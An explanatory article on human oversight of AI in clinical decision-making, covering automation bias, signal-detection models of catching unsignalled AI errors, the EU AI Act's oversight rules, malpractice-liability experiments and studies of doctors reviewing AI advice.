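# Human oversight of AI in critical professional decisions: detecting errors the system does not signal

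## What it means for an AI system to err without signalling it

Human oversight of AI means that a person reviews what an AI system produces, or watches it operate, and can override it. A clinic might use software to classify recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The software does well for months, and the doctor who signs off the results gets used to agreeing with it. Then a change, perhaps a new microphone or a bad update, causes the software to miss murmurs. Every recording still gets a label after the same short wait, and no warning appears. A patient with a leaking valve is sent home as "normal" unless the doctor hears the murmur and trusts that over the label. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) starts from a case much like this one, then describes an experiment in which 48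 physicians worked with a classifier deliberately made to fail.

The doctor here is the overseer, and the missed murmur is an unsignalled error, meaning an output that is false or not what was intended, given without any alarm, hedge or visible fault. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk systems to reduce the risks that remain after technical safeguards, so it matters whether overseers like the doctor can catch such errors.

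*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight as deliberate human activity that aims to mitigate the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. Overseers monitor the system and intervene where needed, and they succeed if harm becomes less likely and less severe. The EU's data protection supervisor, EDPS (2025), likewise asks for a "tangible, positive impact on outcomes". By either test, a doctor who reads every label and signs every form but never corrects an error does not provide effective oversight.

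*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) repeats an existing list of four things an effective overseer needs: the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise the risk, control over their own conduct (which a drunk or exhausted overseer lacks), and the intention to do the job properly. When an error is unsignalled, the overseer lacks the knowledge. The doctor at the heart-sound screen may be rested, conscientious and free to override the system, and still have no sign that this label is different from the last one.

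### Three kinds of failure

Some failures are easy to notice, such as when the screen freezes, the software reports that a recording is too noisy to classify, or the output is plain nonsense. The overseer then has to take over safely, which can be hard.

*Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* describes how an AI system for cancer diagnosis can produce a single wrong output that looks right. The system is usually reliable, but when given a case unlike its training data, it confidently predicts low risk where a safer design would stop. Because nothing in the output reveals the error, the overseer can find it only by comparing the output with something else, such as the recording, the patient or another test.

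A malfunction is a lasting fall in the system's reliability, and it shows only across many outputs. If accuracy drops from 98% to 90%, a doctor who reviews ten recordings in a session will see no errors about a third of the time (0.9 to the tenth power is 0.35), even if they know the right answer to every one. This is why Gaube and colleagues separate real-time oversight, where a radiologist corrects one report, from systemic oversight, where someone such as a developer watches aggregate figures for drift. A doctor may correct several wrong labels without concluding that the software has malfunctioned. Someone watching the aggregate figures may notice the drop but not know which patients it affected.

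### Why people miss what the system got wrong

Research on this uses two main terms, which writers often confuse. Automation bias is accepting an automated recommendation instead of seeking and weighing the evidence oneself, and is usually defined as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". Complacency is checking a system less because it has been reliable. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* gives complacency three parts: a person monitors an automated system, checks it less often than some norm requires, and a failure follows. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation (2010)*, a review of the experiments, reports that complacency appears when other tasks compete with the monitoring for the person's attention.

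That definition depends heavily on its "norm", and it is unclear how much checking is enough when a system is right 98 times in 100. Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009), in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, object that the term "complacency" blames the operator for what may be sensible behaviour. Someone who works with a good alerting tool learns, correctly, that no prompt usually means no problem, and so searches less where there is no prompt. In their study of breast screening, the tool affected readers who reported distrusting it, which complacency does not easily explain. Their objection seems right, and it implies that telling people to be more vigilant won't help much if the lapse comes from a reasonable inference.

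The errors fall into two groups. In an error of omission, the overseer misses a problem because the system did not report it. In an error of commission, the overseer follows the system's wrong advice, either without checking it or despite contrary evidence. In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka measured both with 80 students on a simplified flight task. One group had an automated aid that prompted them about events on their instruments. Skitka told this group that the aid was fallible and the instruments were always right. The aid gave no prompt for six events, and the aided students missed an average of 2.44 of them, compared with 0.18 for students who never had an aid. For six other events the aid gave a wrong instruction, and the aided students followed it an average of 3.92 times.

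Those participants were students using a simulation. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) came closer to professional work, with 120 medical students in their last two years of training. Each prescribing scenario contained one dangerous drug order. The students missed it in 49.1% of scenarios with no decision support, and in 77.8% with software that failed to raise an alert. The faulty software also raised a false alert about a safe drug in the same scenario, so distraction may account for part of the rise. In 64.3% of those scenarios, the students obeyed the false alert and withheld the safe drug.

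When a classifier labels every case, errors of omission and commission are hard to separate, because a "normal" label is both advice and the absence of an alarm. The distinction is still useful because the two errors require different checks. An overseer can check a wrong statement by verifying that particular claim, but to find something the system left out, they have to search the whole case again, which is the work the system was meant to save them.

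### Detection as a trade-off

Catching an unsignalled error means telling wrong outputs from correct ones when they look alike. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed treating this as a problem in signal detection theory, the standard psychological model for judgements of that shape. Picture each output as raising some amount of suspicion in the overseer. Wrong outputs raise more on average, but the two ranges overlap, and the overseer flags whatever passes a threshold. The hit rate, H, is the share of wrong outputs the overseer flags. The false-alarm rate, F, is the share of correct outputs the overseer flags by mistake. Sensitivity, d′, measures how far apart the two ranges lie:

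$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. An overseer who flags wrong and correct outputs at the same rate has a d′ of zero and tells them apart no better than chance.

Suppose a system produces 1,000 outputs, of which 20 are wrong, and the overseer has a hit rate (H) of 40% and a false-alarm rate (F) of 5%. The overseer catches 8 errors, misses 12, and raises 49 false alarms among the 980 correct outputs. Sensitivity (d′) is z(0.40) − z(0.05) = −0.25 + 1.64, or about 1.39. The hospital finds 12 missed errors unacceptable and asks the overseer to be more careful. If the overseer responds only by flagging outputs on weaker suspicion, d′ does not change, and raising the hit rate to 80% also raises the false-alarm rate to about 29%.

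| Overseer | d′ | H | F | Errors caught | Errors passed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.39 | 40% | 5% | 8 | 12 | 49 |
| Lower threshold, same sensitivity | 1.39 | 80% | 29% | 16 | 4 | about 285 |
| Higher sensitivity | 2.49 | 80% | 5% | 16 | 4 | 49 |

An overseer can catch 16 errors in two ways. One is to lower the threshold, but the overseer then flags three outputs in ten, nearly all of them correct. The other is to raise sensitivity, which adds no false alarms but requires better evidence or more skill, and telling the overseer to try harder provides neither.

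Where should the threshold sit? *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed (2026)* gives the standard answer. The overseer should flag an output when the evidence is at least β* times as likely to come from a wrong output as from a correct one, where

$$\beta^* = \frac{P(\text{correct})}{P(\text{wrong})} \times \frac{V_{CR} + C_{FA}}{V_{H} + C_{M}}$$

V stands for the value of a correct rejection (leaving a correct output alone) or a hit, and C for the cost of a false alarm or a miss. In the example the first fraction is 980/20, or 49, which pushes the threshold up. Working backwards, and assuming that both ranges of suspicion have the same spread, the original overseer's threshold is the best one if getting a wrong output right matters about 13 times as much as getting a correct output right. The 80% threshold is best if it matters about 60 times as much. For a missed heart defect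 60 may well be the better figure, provided the clinic can afford to re-examine 300 cases in every 1,000. (Rare errors may also change how well people look, which is a separate matter from where they ought to set the bar.)

*Same Performance, Hidden Bias (2026)* points out that accuracy and agreement with the AI, the figures most studies report, do not reveal whether an interface has shifted the user's threshold. The hit rate, H, is also hard to estimate from a small test. If a test contains only four errors and the overseer catches them all, H is 100% and z(H) is infinite. The usual correction adds 0.5 to the number of hits and 1 to the number of errors, which gives 4.5/5, or 90%. This makes z(H) finite, but four errors are still too few to estimate anyone's true hit rate reliably.

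### Why multiplying two error rates misleads

The rate of undetected errors is the system's error rate multiplied by the share of wrong outputs that the overseer misses. In the worked example, the system was wrong in 2% of cases and the overseer missed 60% of those errors, leaving 12 undetected errors in 1,000 outputs. A hospital might underestimate the risk to patients by multiplying the 2% by the error rate of its doctors working alone. If that rate were 10%, the hospital would expect undetected errors in 0.2% of cases, or 2 in 1,000.

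Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, set out the correct form for breast screening, where software marks suspicious features on an X-ray and a human reader decides. For patients who have cancer, the chance that the reader misses it is

$$P(H_f) = P(H_f \mid M_s)\,P(M_s) + P(H_f \mid M_f)\,P(M_f)$$

where H_f means that the human fails, M_f that the machine fails and M_s that it succeeds. The last term is the risk from unsignalled errors. It contains the chance of a human miss *given that the machine has just failed*, and nobody can read that off a test of doctors working alone.

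The conditional figure can be higher for two quite different reasons. One is shared difficulty. Say one cancer film in ten is hard, and the software misses half the hard films and 2% of the rest, while the reader misses 60% of the hard films and 5% of the rest. Overall the software misses 6.8% and the reader 10.5%, and multiplying gives 0.7%. But their misses pile up on the same films, and the true rate of joint failure is 3.1%, even if the reader never looks at the software's marks. (The sum can also come out the other way. If the software mostly fails on films that people find easy, multiplying overstates the risk, and Strigini and colleagues count that as useful diversity.)

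The other reason is that the wrong output changes the reader's judgement. Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, isolated this effect by showing radiologists the same chest films with and without sham AI results. For four films that showed a lung cancer, the sham result was "normal". The radiologists missed 2.7% of these cancers without an AI result and between 20.7% and 33.0% with the sham one, depending on how the experimenters presented it. Since the films were identical, difficulty cannot explain the gap. The estimate is rough because it rests on five radiologists and four films. The interval around the 33.0% runs from 21.5% to 46.9%, but even its lower end is about eight times the unaided rate.

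### Two standards of success

Schlicker and colleagues offer two possible standards for what the overseer and the system should achieve together. The pair should do better than the system alone, or no worse than the unaided professional. Gaube and colleagues reserve the word "synergy" for the more demanding case in which the pair does better than either the system or the professional alone.

Whether oversight appears to help can depend on whether the overseer and system together are compared with the system alone or with a doctor working alone. In the worked example, the system alone makes 20 errors in 1,000 cases and the doctor alone makes 100. If every false alarm ends with the overseer replacing a right answer with a wrong one, the pair makes 12 + 49 = 61 errors, which is worse than the system alone but better than the doctor alone. If a flag leads to a further test that settles the question,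 only the 12 errors remain, fewer than either makes alone. Suppose the system malfunctions and gets 400 of 1,000 outputs wrong, while H and F stay the same. The overseer then misses 240 errors and, if each false alarm again spoils a right answer, adds 30. The pair's 270 errors are fewer than the system's 400 but far more than the doctor's 100.

A good average can also hide poor performance on the errors a system does not signal. Across all 100 events in Skitka's flight task, students with the aid responded correctly to an average of 88.67, compared with 83.68 for those without it. But the students with the aid did much worse than the others on the events it failed to report. Similarly, a hospital could meet the unaided standard on its yearly figures while the patients on whom the system errs fare worse than they would have without it.

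There are four competing views on how to protect those patients. The first is that a qualified professional is a sufficient safeguard, because the training that lets a doctor or pilot do the task also lets them see when a machine has done it badly. The second is that reviewers, including experts, miss errors nobody flags, and that neither skill nor good intentions reliably prevent this. A third, more hopeful view is that reviewers can catch these errors if the review is better designed, for example through cognitive forcing, which makes them commit to a judgement before they see the system's answer. The fourth is that safety should not depend on anyone noticing the error, so there must already be an independent check in place, meaning a second source of evidence that does not fail for the same reason as the first.

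## The view that a qualified professional is a sufficient safeguard

People who hold this view point out that the professional knows things the software does not. A cardiologist has met the patient, and a reactor operator knows which pump was under repair this morning, while the software has only the data it was given. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* (O’Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from a trial of AMIE, an experimental medical system built on one of Google's language models. AMIE had two conflicting measurements of how well a patient's heart was pumping, and reported that one of them must be wrong. The cardiologist found in the chart that both were right, because the patient had received treatment between the two scans.

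Local knowledge can help in the same way. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) describes a language-model adviser in Kenyan clinics that flagged a blood-oxygen level of 95% as abnormal. That level is unremarkable in Nairobi, which is about 1,800 metres above sea level.

The professional is also accountable for the result. A doctor can lose a lawsuit or a licence over a bad decision, and so has a reason to check a machine's recommendation carefully before accepting it. The World Medical Association calls the physician "the final decision-maker", who should keep ultimate clinical responsibility. A framework from the American Medical Association, the largest US physicians' group, likewise insists that humans must stay in the loop and that nothing can replace them, according to Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the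 age of AI* (2026).

These are good reasons to involve a doctor, but weaker reasons to expect the doctor to catch an error the system does not signal, because knowledge of the patient helps only if the doctor applies it to the output that is wrong. In the heart-scan case, AMIE had flagged the discrepancy, so the cardiologist knew where to look.

### The rules that rest on this view

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers, the companies that develop high-risk systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, watch for anomalies and unexpected performance, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. The overseer must also be able to "remain aware" of a possible tendency towards automation bias.

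Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe the Act is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias, but they argue that it places the duty concerning that bias on the wrong party. Providers must enable overseers to be aware of automation bias, but the bias occurs in the hospital or office that uses the system. Those organisations, which the Act calls deployers, must assign competent people to oversee the system, but the duty concerning automation bias does not apply to them. That duty would also be hard to enforce. To prove that an overseer relied too much on the system, a regulator needs to know the right decision, which for many decisions nobody knows.

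Awareness is also a limited remedy because a radiologist who knows that people over-trust software still doesn't know which of today's forty reports to doubt. Like any instruction to be more careful, a warning about over-trust may lead the radiologist to doubt more reports, but it is unlikely to improve their ability to tell which ones are wrong. While the Act was being drafted, the European Parliament warned that a human in the loop was "not feasible in all cases" as a corrective, but the final recitals do not repeat that warning.

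The Act requires more than human oversight. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) lists its other duties, including risk management, data quality, record-keeping and accuracy. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, Article 14 also generally requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, but it does not require this for a diagnosis.

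As passed in 2024, the Act set start dates of August 2026 for most high-risk systems and August 2027 for AI in regulated products, including many medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. On either timetable, Article 14 does not yet apply to AI in medical devices as of December 2026.

The April 2024 policy of the US Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB), *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice*, makes the physician "ultimately responsible for the use of AI" and accountable for any harm. The policy is nonbinding, as the legal news site JD Supra notes, but the 71 boards that the FSMB represents license and discipline physicians.

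Under the policy, a doctor who follows the AI's advice needs a rationale, and without one may fall short of the standard of care even if the patient does well. A doctor who departs from the advice must document why and be ready to defend the decision if the patient does badly. The reason should generally be that following the advice would have breached the standard of care. This makes disagreeing harder to justify than agreeing, since a doctor may suspect that the advice is wrong for a particular patient without being able to show that following it would breach that standard.

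The FSMB accepts that some systems are too complex for anyone to explain step by step, but it still expects the doctor to offer a reasonable interpretation of how the system reached its output. Ashoo (2026), in *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?*, doubts this is workable. A doctor can easily check whether a cited study exists. Checking whether the system has read the study correctly takes much longer, and checking whether the conclusion follows from all the evidence and suits this patient can mean redoing the work. The system's own explanation doesn't remove the need for these checks, because it is also generated text and may not reflect how the system arrived at the answer.

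### What doctors did with AI advice

The AMIE trial offers some of the best evidence for the view. O'Sullivan and colleagues took the records of 107 consecutive patients from a Stanford heart clinic, most of them with a suspected inherited heart disease. Two general cardiologists from a pool of nine assessed each patient's records. One of the two, chosen at random, worked with AMIE and could read its assessment and question it in a chat window. AMIE had only the written test reports, while both cardiologists could also look at the original scans and traces. Specialists in inherited heart disease then judged the paired assessments without knowing which had been made with AMIE.

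The specialists found clinically significant errors in 24.3% of the unassisted assessments (26) and 13.1% of the assisted ones (14). Important content was missing from 37.4% of the unassisted assessments and 17.8% of the assisted ones. The cardiologist did clearly better with AMIE than alone.

But that improvement could come from good advice, even if the cardiologists were not good at catching bad advice. O’Sullivan and colleagues report clinically significant hallucinations, meaning content that AMIE made up or got wrong, in 6.5% of cases (seven cases), and conclude that hallucinations are "most often identified" under a cardiologist's oversight. The cardiologists who were using AMIE reported these hallucinations, so the figure excludes any that fooled them. Some of the reported hallucinations were also diagnostic claims that contradicted the cardiologist's opinion, and AMIE may have been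 right about some of those.

The specialists' ratings allow a very rough estimate of the hit rate, assuming that all seven reported hallucinations were real and that the cardiologists corrected them. The cardiologists caught everything that mattered if none of the 14 errors left in the assisted assessments came from AMIE, but only seven of 21, or a third, if all 14 did. The published figures are compatible with either. The trial may also have made the cardiologists more alert than usual, because after every case they were asked on the form whether AMIE had hallucinated or left something out.

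When a cardiologist challenged AMIE about a finding it had invented, AMIE withdrew the claim. This is useful, but only if the cardiologist already suspects an error.

Agweyu and colleagues had an error count that did not depend on the overseers. They studied 16 clinics run by Penda Health, a private company in and around Nairobi, between July and September 2024. Most of the clinicians were clinical officers, who are licensed to diagnose and prescribe but are not physicians. The clinicians could press a button to have GPT-4o, an OpenAI model since superseded, comment on their notes. Penda later recruited a panel of physicians, who reviewed 1,469 of these consultations.

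The panel found hallucinations in 50 responses, or 3.4%. Several were misread abbreviations, such as "FGC", which the clinicians used for "fair general condition" and the model expanded to "female genital circumcision". A clinician who had written the note would presumably spot that error at once. Still, the 3.4% does not measure how often anyone noticed the errors.

The panel judged that 115 responses contained a potentially harmful recommendation, and that 37 of these were a major safety concern. The clinicians appeared to adopt the harmful advice fully in 25 of the 115 cases and partly in 42. They did not act on it in the other 48 (42%).

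Even the 42% may overstate how much harmful advice the clinicians detected. They made no changes in response to the model in 62% of all consultations, and someone who ignores most advice will avoid some bad advice without recognising it. According to the study, they took up 22% of the beneficial advice and 58% of the harmful advice, whereas clinicians who could tell the two apart should take up a larger share of the beneficial advice.

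There is a partial explanation that is kinder to the clinicians. When Agweyu and colleagues audited the cases rated as major, many turned out to be matters of judgement, and most involved omissions, such as the model endorsing a wrong treatment that the clinician had already written down. "Adopting" that advice just meant leaving one's own mistake in place, whereas good advice often required a change of mind. So the 58% probably exaggerates how often the model led clinicians astray. It is still bad news for the idea that the clinician and the model will catch each other's errors. (Follow-up reviews found no patients harmed as a result.)

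A defender of the view could fairly reply that clinical officers have less training than the cardiologists at Stanford. A specialist may well catch more errors, but the AMIE trial can't show whether this is true because nobody counted the errors its cardiologists missed.

### Whether an absence of copying shows detection

In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked for signs that doctors were adopting an AI's assessments wholesale. Their chatbot, PreA, interviewed patients at two hospitals in western China and sent the specialist a report containing the patient's history, possible diagnoses and suggested tests. The researchers randomly assigned 2,069 patients to use PreA alone, use it with a helper, or go straight to one of 111 specialists. Consultations averaged 3.14 minutes for patients who had used PreA alone and 4.41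 minutes for those who had not used it.

To test for copying, Tao and colleagues trained a classifier to tell PreA patients' notes from other patients' notes, using 876 sets of notes. The classifier did no better than chance, with an F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) of 0.57 (P = 0.81). The numbers of diagnoses, tests and treatments did not differ significantly either. Tao and colleagues call this "compelling evidence" that doctors were not directly adopting what the model wrote.

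The result is less reassuring than it sounds. The specialists read each report on the patient's phone, an arrangement Tao and colleagues chose to prevent copying into the notes. A doctor can also accept a wrong diagnosis without copying any text. For example, a doctor might read "gastritis", stop considering the heart, and write up gastritis in their usual style. A classifier that looks for systematic differences between two sets of notes is unlikely to detect a few cases like that.

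The trial itself provides evidence that the classifier was not very sensitive. Of the 72 specialists who found PreA useful for their decisions, 63 named its diagnostic suggestions as one of its most valuable features. If those suggestions did influence the specialists, the classifier did not detect it, and it would probably have missed the influence of wrong suggestions too.

Tao and colleagues also compared the reports with what the doctors wrote. The diagnoses agreed in 66.7% of cases and conflicted in fewer than 6%. In the rest, the doctor left the field blank. When doctors recorded a diagnosis, it matched the report more than 90% of the time. PreA may have been right that often, or the doctors may have deferred to it after spending an average of 15 seconds on each report. To distinguish these explanations, an independent panel would have to identify the wrong reports and check what the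 doctors did with each one. The specialists examined the patients after reading the reports, which gave them a chance to notice when a report was wrong. The trial did not measure how often they noticed.

### Whether accountability makes doctors check

The view also holds that doctors will check carefully because they answer for the result. Whether they do depends largely on what the law punishes. Michael Bernstein, who led the experiment with sham AI results on chest films, has also tested how jurors treat radiologists who disagree with AI. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes how more than 1,300 members of the public acted as jurors in hypothetical lawsuits over a missed brain bleed and a missed lung abnormality. The radiologist made the same mistake in every version, and only the information about AI changed.

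| Missed brain bleed | Share siding with the patient |
|---|---|
| No AI mentioned | just over 56% |
| AI also missed it | 50% |
| AI also missed it, and jurors knew how often its negative results are wrong | about 33% |
| AI found it and the radiologist disagreed | 72.9% |

*Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that 78.7% sided with the patient in the lung case when the AI had found the cancer.

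Under these numbers, a radiologist has different incentives for different errors. If the AI wrongly reports "no bleed", a radiologist who agrees with it risks losing about half the time, so there is still good reason to look carefully. That is close to the risk without any AI, and the six-point difference could be due to chance. The incentive weakens if the jurors hear that the AI sometimes misses bleeds. If the AI reports a bleed that isn't there, the radiologist gains little by correctly overruling it, and would face the worst odds in the table if the bleed proved real. Ordering another scan is safer, and Bernstein told Bettelheim that such defensive medicine is one of his concerns.

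Other experiments concern treatment. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, gave 2,000 US adults a story in which a doctor accepts or rejects an AI's recommendation and the patient is harmed. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment with 1,202 US adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. The physicians' views matter because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts. In the story, the AI recommends either a standard or a nonstandard dose of chemotherapy for a woman with ovarian cancer. Participants rated how reasonable the doctor's decision was on a scale from 1 to 7.

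The US adults rated a doctor who used the standard dose 5.45 if the AI had recommended it and 5.03 if the AI had advised against it. For the nonstandard dose, the ratings were 5.16 with the AI's support and 4.74 without it. The AI's support therefore raised the rating by about 0.4 of a point for either dose. The German physicians also rated a doctor who accepted standard advice higher than one who rejected it (6.03 versus 5.31).

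Participants gave the lowest US rating, 4.74, to the doctor who rejected standard advice and did something else. This is awkward for the view, because its best argument is that the doctor knows when a particular patient is an exception. When the software recommends the usual dose and the doctor knows why it is wrong for the patient, acting on that knowledge is the hardest choice to defend. The penalty is modest, since even 4.74 is above the middle of the scale. When the AI recommended the nonstandard dose, participants judged accepting and rejecting it about equally reasonable, so the law seems less likely to deter doctors from resisting unusual advice.

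All these participants were judging a story in which the patient had already been harmed. The experiments show what doctors have reason to fear, but none measured how doctors check their work. A careful procedure can still protect a doctor who misses an error. In another of Bernstein's experiments, reported by the managed-care journal AJMC (2026), the AI flagged a brain bleed and the radiologist wrongly overruled it. Of the jurors told that the radiologist had read the scan once, already knowing the AI's result, 74.7% sided with the patient. That fell to 52.9% when the radiologist had read it first without the AI and then again with it, even though the radiologist still missed the bleed.

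Making the professional responsible can also reduce the pressure on the system's developer. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*, mentions a wrongful-death case in Alabama over a tool that screened for heart abnormalities. The developer escaped liability because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors.

The AMA insists on the doctor's central role, but it now wants limits on what doctors are held responsible for. In November 2026 it called for laws to protect physicians when an AI product injures a patient despite being used as intended. In one of its examples, a system makes a plausible recommendation from incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis, and the physician may be unable to verify the inputs. The system does not signal the error, and the doctor may have no facts that the system lacks. The threat of a lawsuit gives the doctor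 more reason to look for a missing result but does not help the doctor recognize that it is missing.

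## The view that reviewers miss errors nobody flags

People who hold the second view agree that the doctor is skilled, careful and answerable for the result. They doubt that this is enough, because a machine's answer can affect the judgement of the person checking it. Suppose the doctor at the heart-sound screen hears a faint whoosh in a recording that the software has already labelled "normal". The doctor could let the error through by a series of reasonable steps. Having seen the label, the doctor expects a normal heart and takes the whoosh for noise. The software has been right for months, so one listen seems enough. If the doctor still suspects a murmur, the software's better record is a reason to accept the label.

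### How an answer shifts the reviewer's judgement

Hearing the whoosh as noise because of the label is an example of anchoring, in which people give too much weight to the first piece of information they receive. To measure it, researchers ask someone for an initial estimate (I), show them advice (A), and record their final estimate (F). The weight of advice is the share of the distance that the person moves:

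$$w = \frac{F - I}{A - I}$$

If a pathologist estimates that 40% of the cells in a sample are tumour cells, the software's estimate is 60%, and the pathologist settles on 50%, the weight given to the software's estimate is 0.5. It would be 0 if the pathologist had stayed at 40% and 1 if the pathologist had moved to 60%.

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) note in *Stuck on Suggestions* that it is generally rational to give independent, well-meant advice about half the weight, and that people usually give it only about 30%. But the pathologist has to choose a weight without knowing whether the software's figure is wrong in that case. At a weight of 0.5, half of the software's error ends up in the final estimate.

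Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in 20 image patches, first alone and then, after a two-week break, with an AI's estimate in view. The experts did better overall with the AI. Its estimates influenced their final answers almost as much as their own earlier estimates did, and more when they were short of time. In about 7% of consultations, a wrong AI estimate overturned an expert's correct one. Some of that may be ordinary inconsistency, since few people would give the same estimate twice, two weeks apart.

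An AI system can have this effect without recommending anything. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), clinicians chose treatment plans for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. One version of the AI only named options to consider. When those options were poor, clinicians chose one of them 17.8% of the time, compared with 1.8% for those working unaided. Another version named options to avoid, and when it wrongly listed a good plan, the share of clinicians choosing it fell from 15.5% to 4.1%.

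The effect may not depend much on whether the advice comes from a machine. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice, labeled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert. Their accuracy fell by a similar amount in both cases.

### Why a reviewer might doubt themselves first

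The software's perceived accuracy, rather than anchoring, explains why a doctor who has noticed the murmur would still defer to the label. Suppose the doctor classifies 75% of recordings correctly, believes that the software is right 96% of the time, and assumes that their errors are independent. There are only two possible labels, so when the doctor and software disagree, exactly one of them is right. The software is right and the doctor wrong in 0.96 × 0.25 = 24% of all cases. The doctor is right and the software wrong in 0.04 × 0.75 = 3%. The software is therefore right in 24 out of every 27 disagreements, or 89%, so it is reasonable for the doctor to defer to it given what they know.

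If the software's accuracy falls to 60%, the doctor is right in two out of three disagreements, by the same arithmetic, and should stop deferring. But the screen looks the same as before, so a doctor who still believes the software is 96% accurate will keep deferring.

The doctor's one clue is how often they disagree with the software. That rate would rise from 27% of recordings to 45%, and to 75% if every label were wrong. But a doctor who tracked it would learn only that something had changed. The recordings might have become harder, or the doctor might be tired. A doctor who has relaxed after months of good labels, and now listens once instead of three times, will also notice fewer disagreements.

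### A heart-sound classifier that got worse

Schlicker and colleagues put 48 participants in almost exactly this position, telling them that the classifier had been 96% accurate in validation. The participants judged 40 recordings in four blocks of ten. The researchers had edited the labels by hand so that nine were right in the first block, six in the second, five in the third and none in the fourth. Half the participants saw the label before hearing the recording. The other half listened and answered first, then saw the label and could change their answer.

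Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Afterwards, only six (12.5%) volunteered that the system had got worse. When the researchers asked directly about changes, 18 (37.5%) said it had become less reliable. The other 30 did not, although they had just worked through ten wrong labels in a row.

These figures also give rough hit and false-alarm rates. Every label in the last block was wrong, so participants could be right only by overriding it, and their 58% accuracy is the hit rate for that block. In the first block, nine labels were right and one was wrong, so an accuracy of 81% means that participants overrode between 10% and 21% of the correct labels, depending on how many participants caught the wrong one. They could clearly tell right labels from wrong ones to some degree, but they accepted about four in ten of the wrong labels in the last block.

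The 24 participants who answered before seeing the label provide an unaided baseline. Their first answers were about as accurate at the end as at the beginning. In the first block, while the software was working, participants with the labels did worse than its 90% accuracy because they overrode correct labels. From the second block onwards, when the software was failing, accuracy with the labels was lower than the unaided baseline but higher than the software's.

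The results from participants who answered first also help distinguish anchoring from self-doubt. The label cannot have anchored their first answers, because they had not seen it yet. Even so, only 52% of their final answers in the last block were correct, compared with 65% in the group that saw the label first. Making people answer first is a form of cognitive forcing, and here it did not help. Many of these participants must have abandoned correct first answers, which looks more like self-doubt than anchoring.

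Schlicker and colleagues also lean towards self-doubt as the explanation. They report that participants' confidence in their own first answers had dropped by the third block, although those answers were no less accurate, while trust in the system did not drop measurably until the fourth. They call this reading tentative, and it should remain so because a decline in trust was harder to detect. Participants rated their confidence after every recording but their trust only after every fifth, and the trust ratings varied much more from person to person. Over the whole experiment, trust in the system and confidence in the final answers fell by almost the same amount, a little over a third of a point on a five-point scale.

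Over a third of the "physicians" were final-year medical students, and only 11 of the 48 were experienced doctors, though experience made no difference to the results. Everyone saw the blocks in the same order, so fatigue or practice could have affected the results. In the last block, the researchers also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as an extra sign that something was badly wrong, so it is hard to say how much of the final drop came from the labels. The mismatch can't explain all of the drop, because participants' first answers did not get worse in that block. The mismatch was also a visible fault, so the errors in the last block were not strictly unsignalled, yet most participants still did not report that the system had become less reliable.

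### Radiologists and wrong mammogram categories

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) examined whether experience protects radiologists from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. They asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and give each a BI-RADS category, a standard rating that helps doctors decide what to do next. The radiologists believed that an AI system was suggesting the categories, but the researchers had invented the system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust it. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

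The trade magazine Diagnostic Imaging, in *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment*, gives the average experience of each group.

| Radiologists | Average experience with mammograms | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 inexperienced | 5 months | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| 11 moderately experienced | 13 months | 81.3% | 24.8% |
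| 5 very experienced | almost 11 years | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Beginners did about as well as radiologists with a decade of practice when the suggestions were correct. Experience helped a good deal when the suggestions were wrong, but even the most experienced radiologists gave the wrong category more often than the right one. They got five or six of the 12 right, compared with two or three for the beginners. The two less experienced groups had similar results, perhaps because a radiologist with 13 months of mammography is still fairly new to it.

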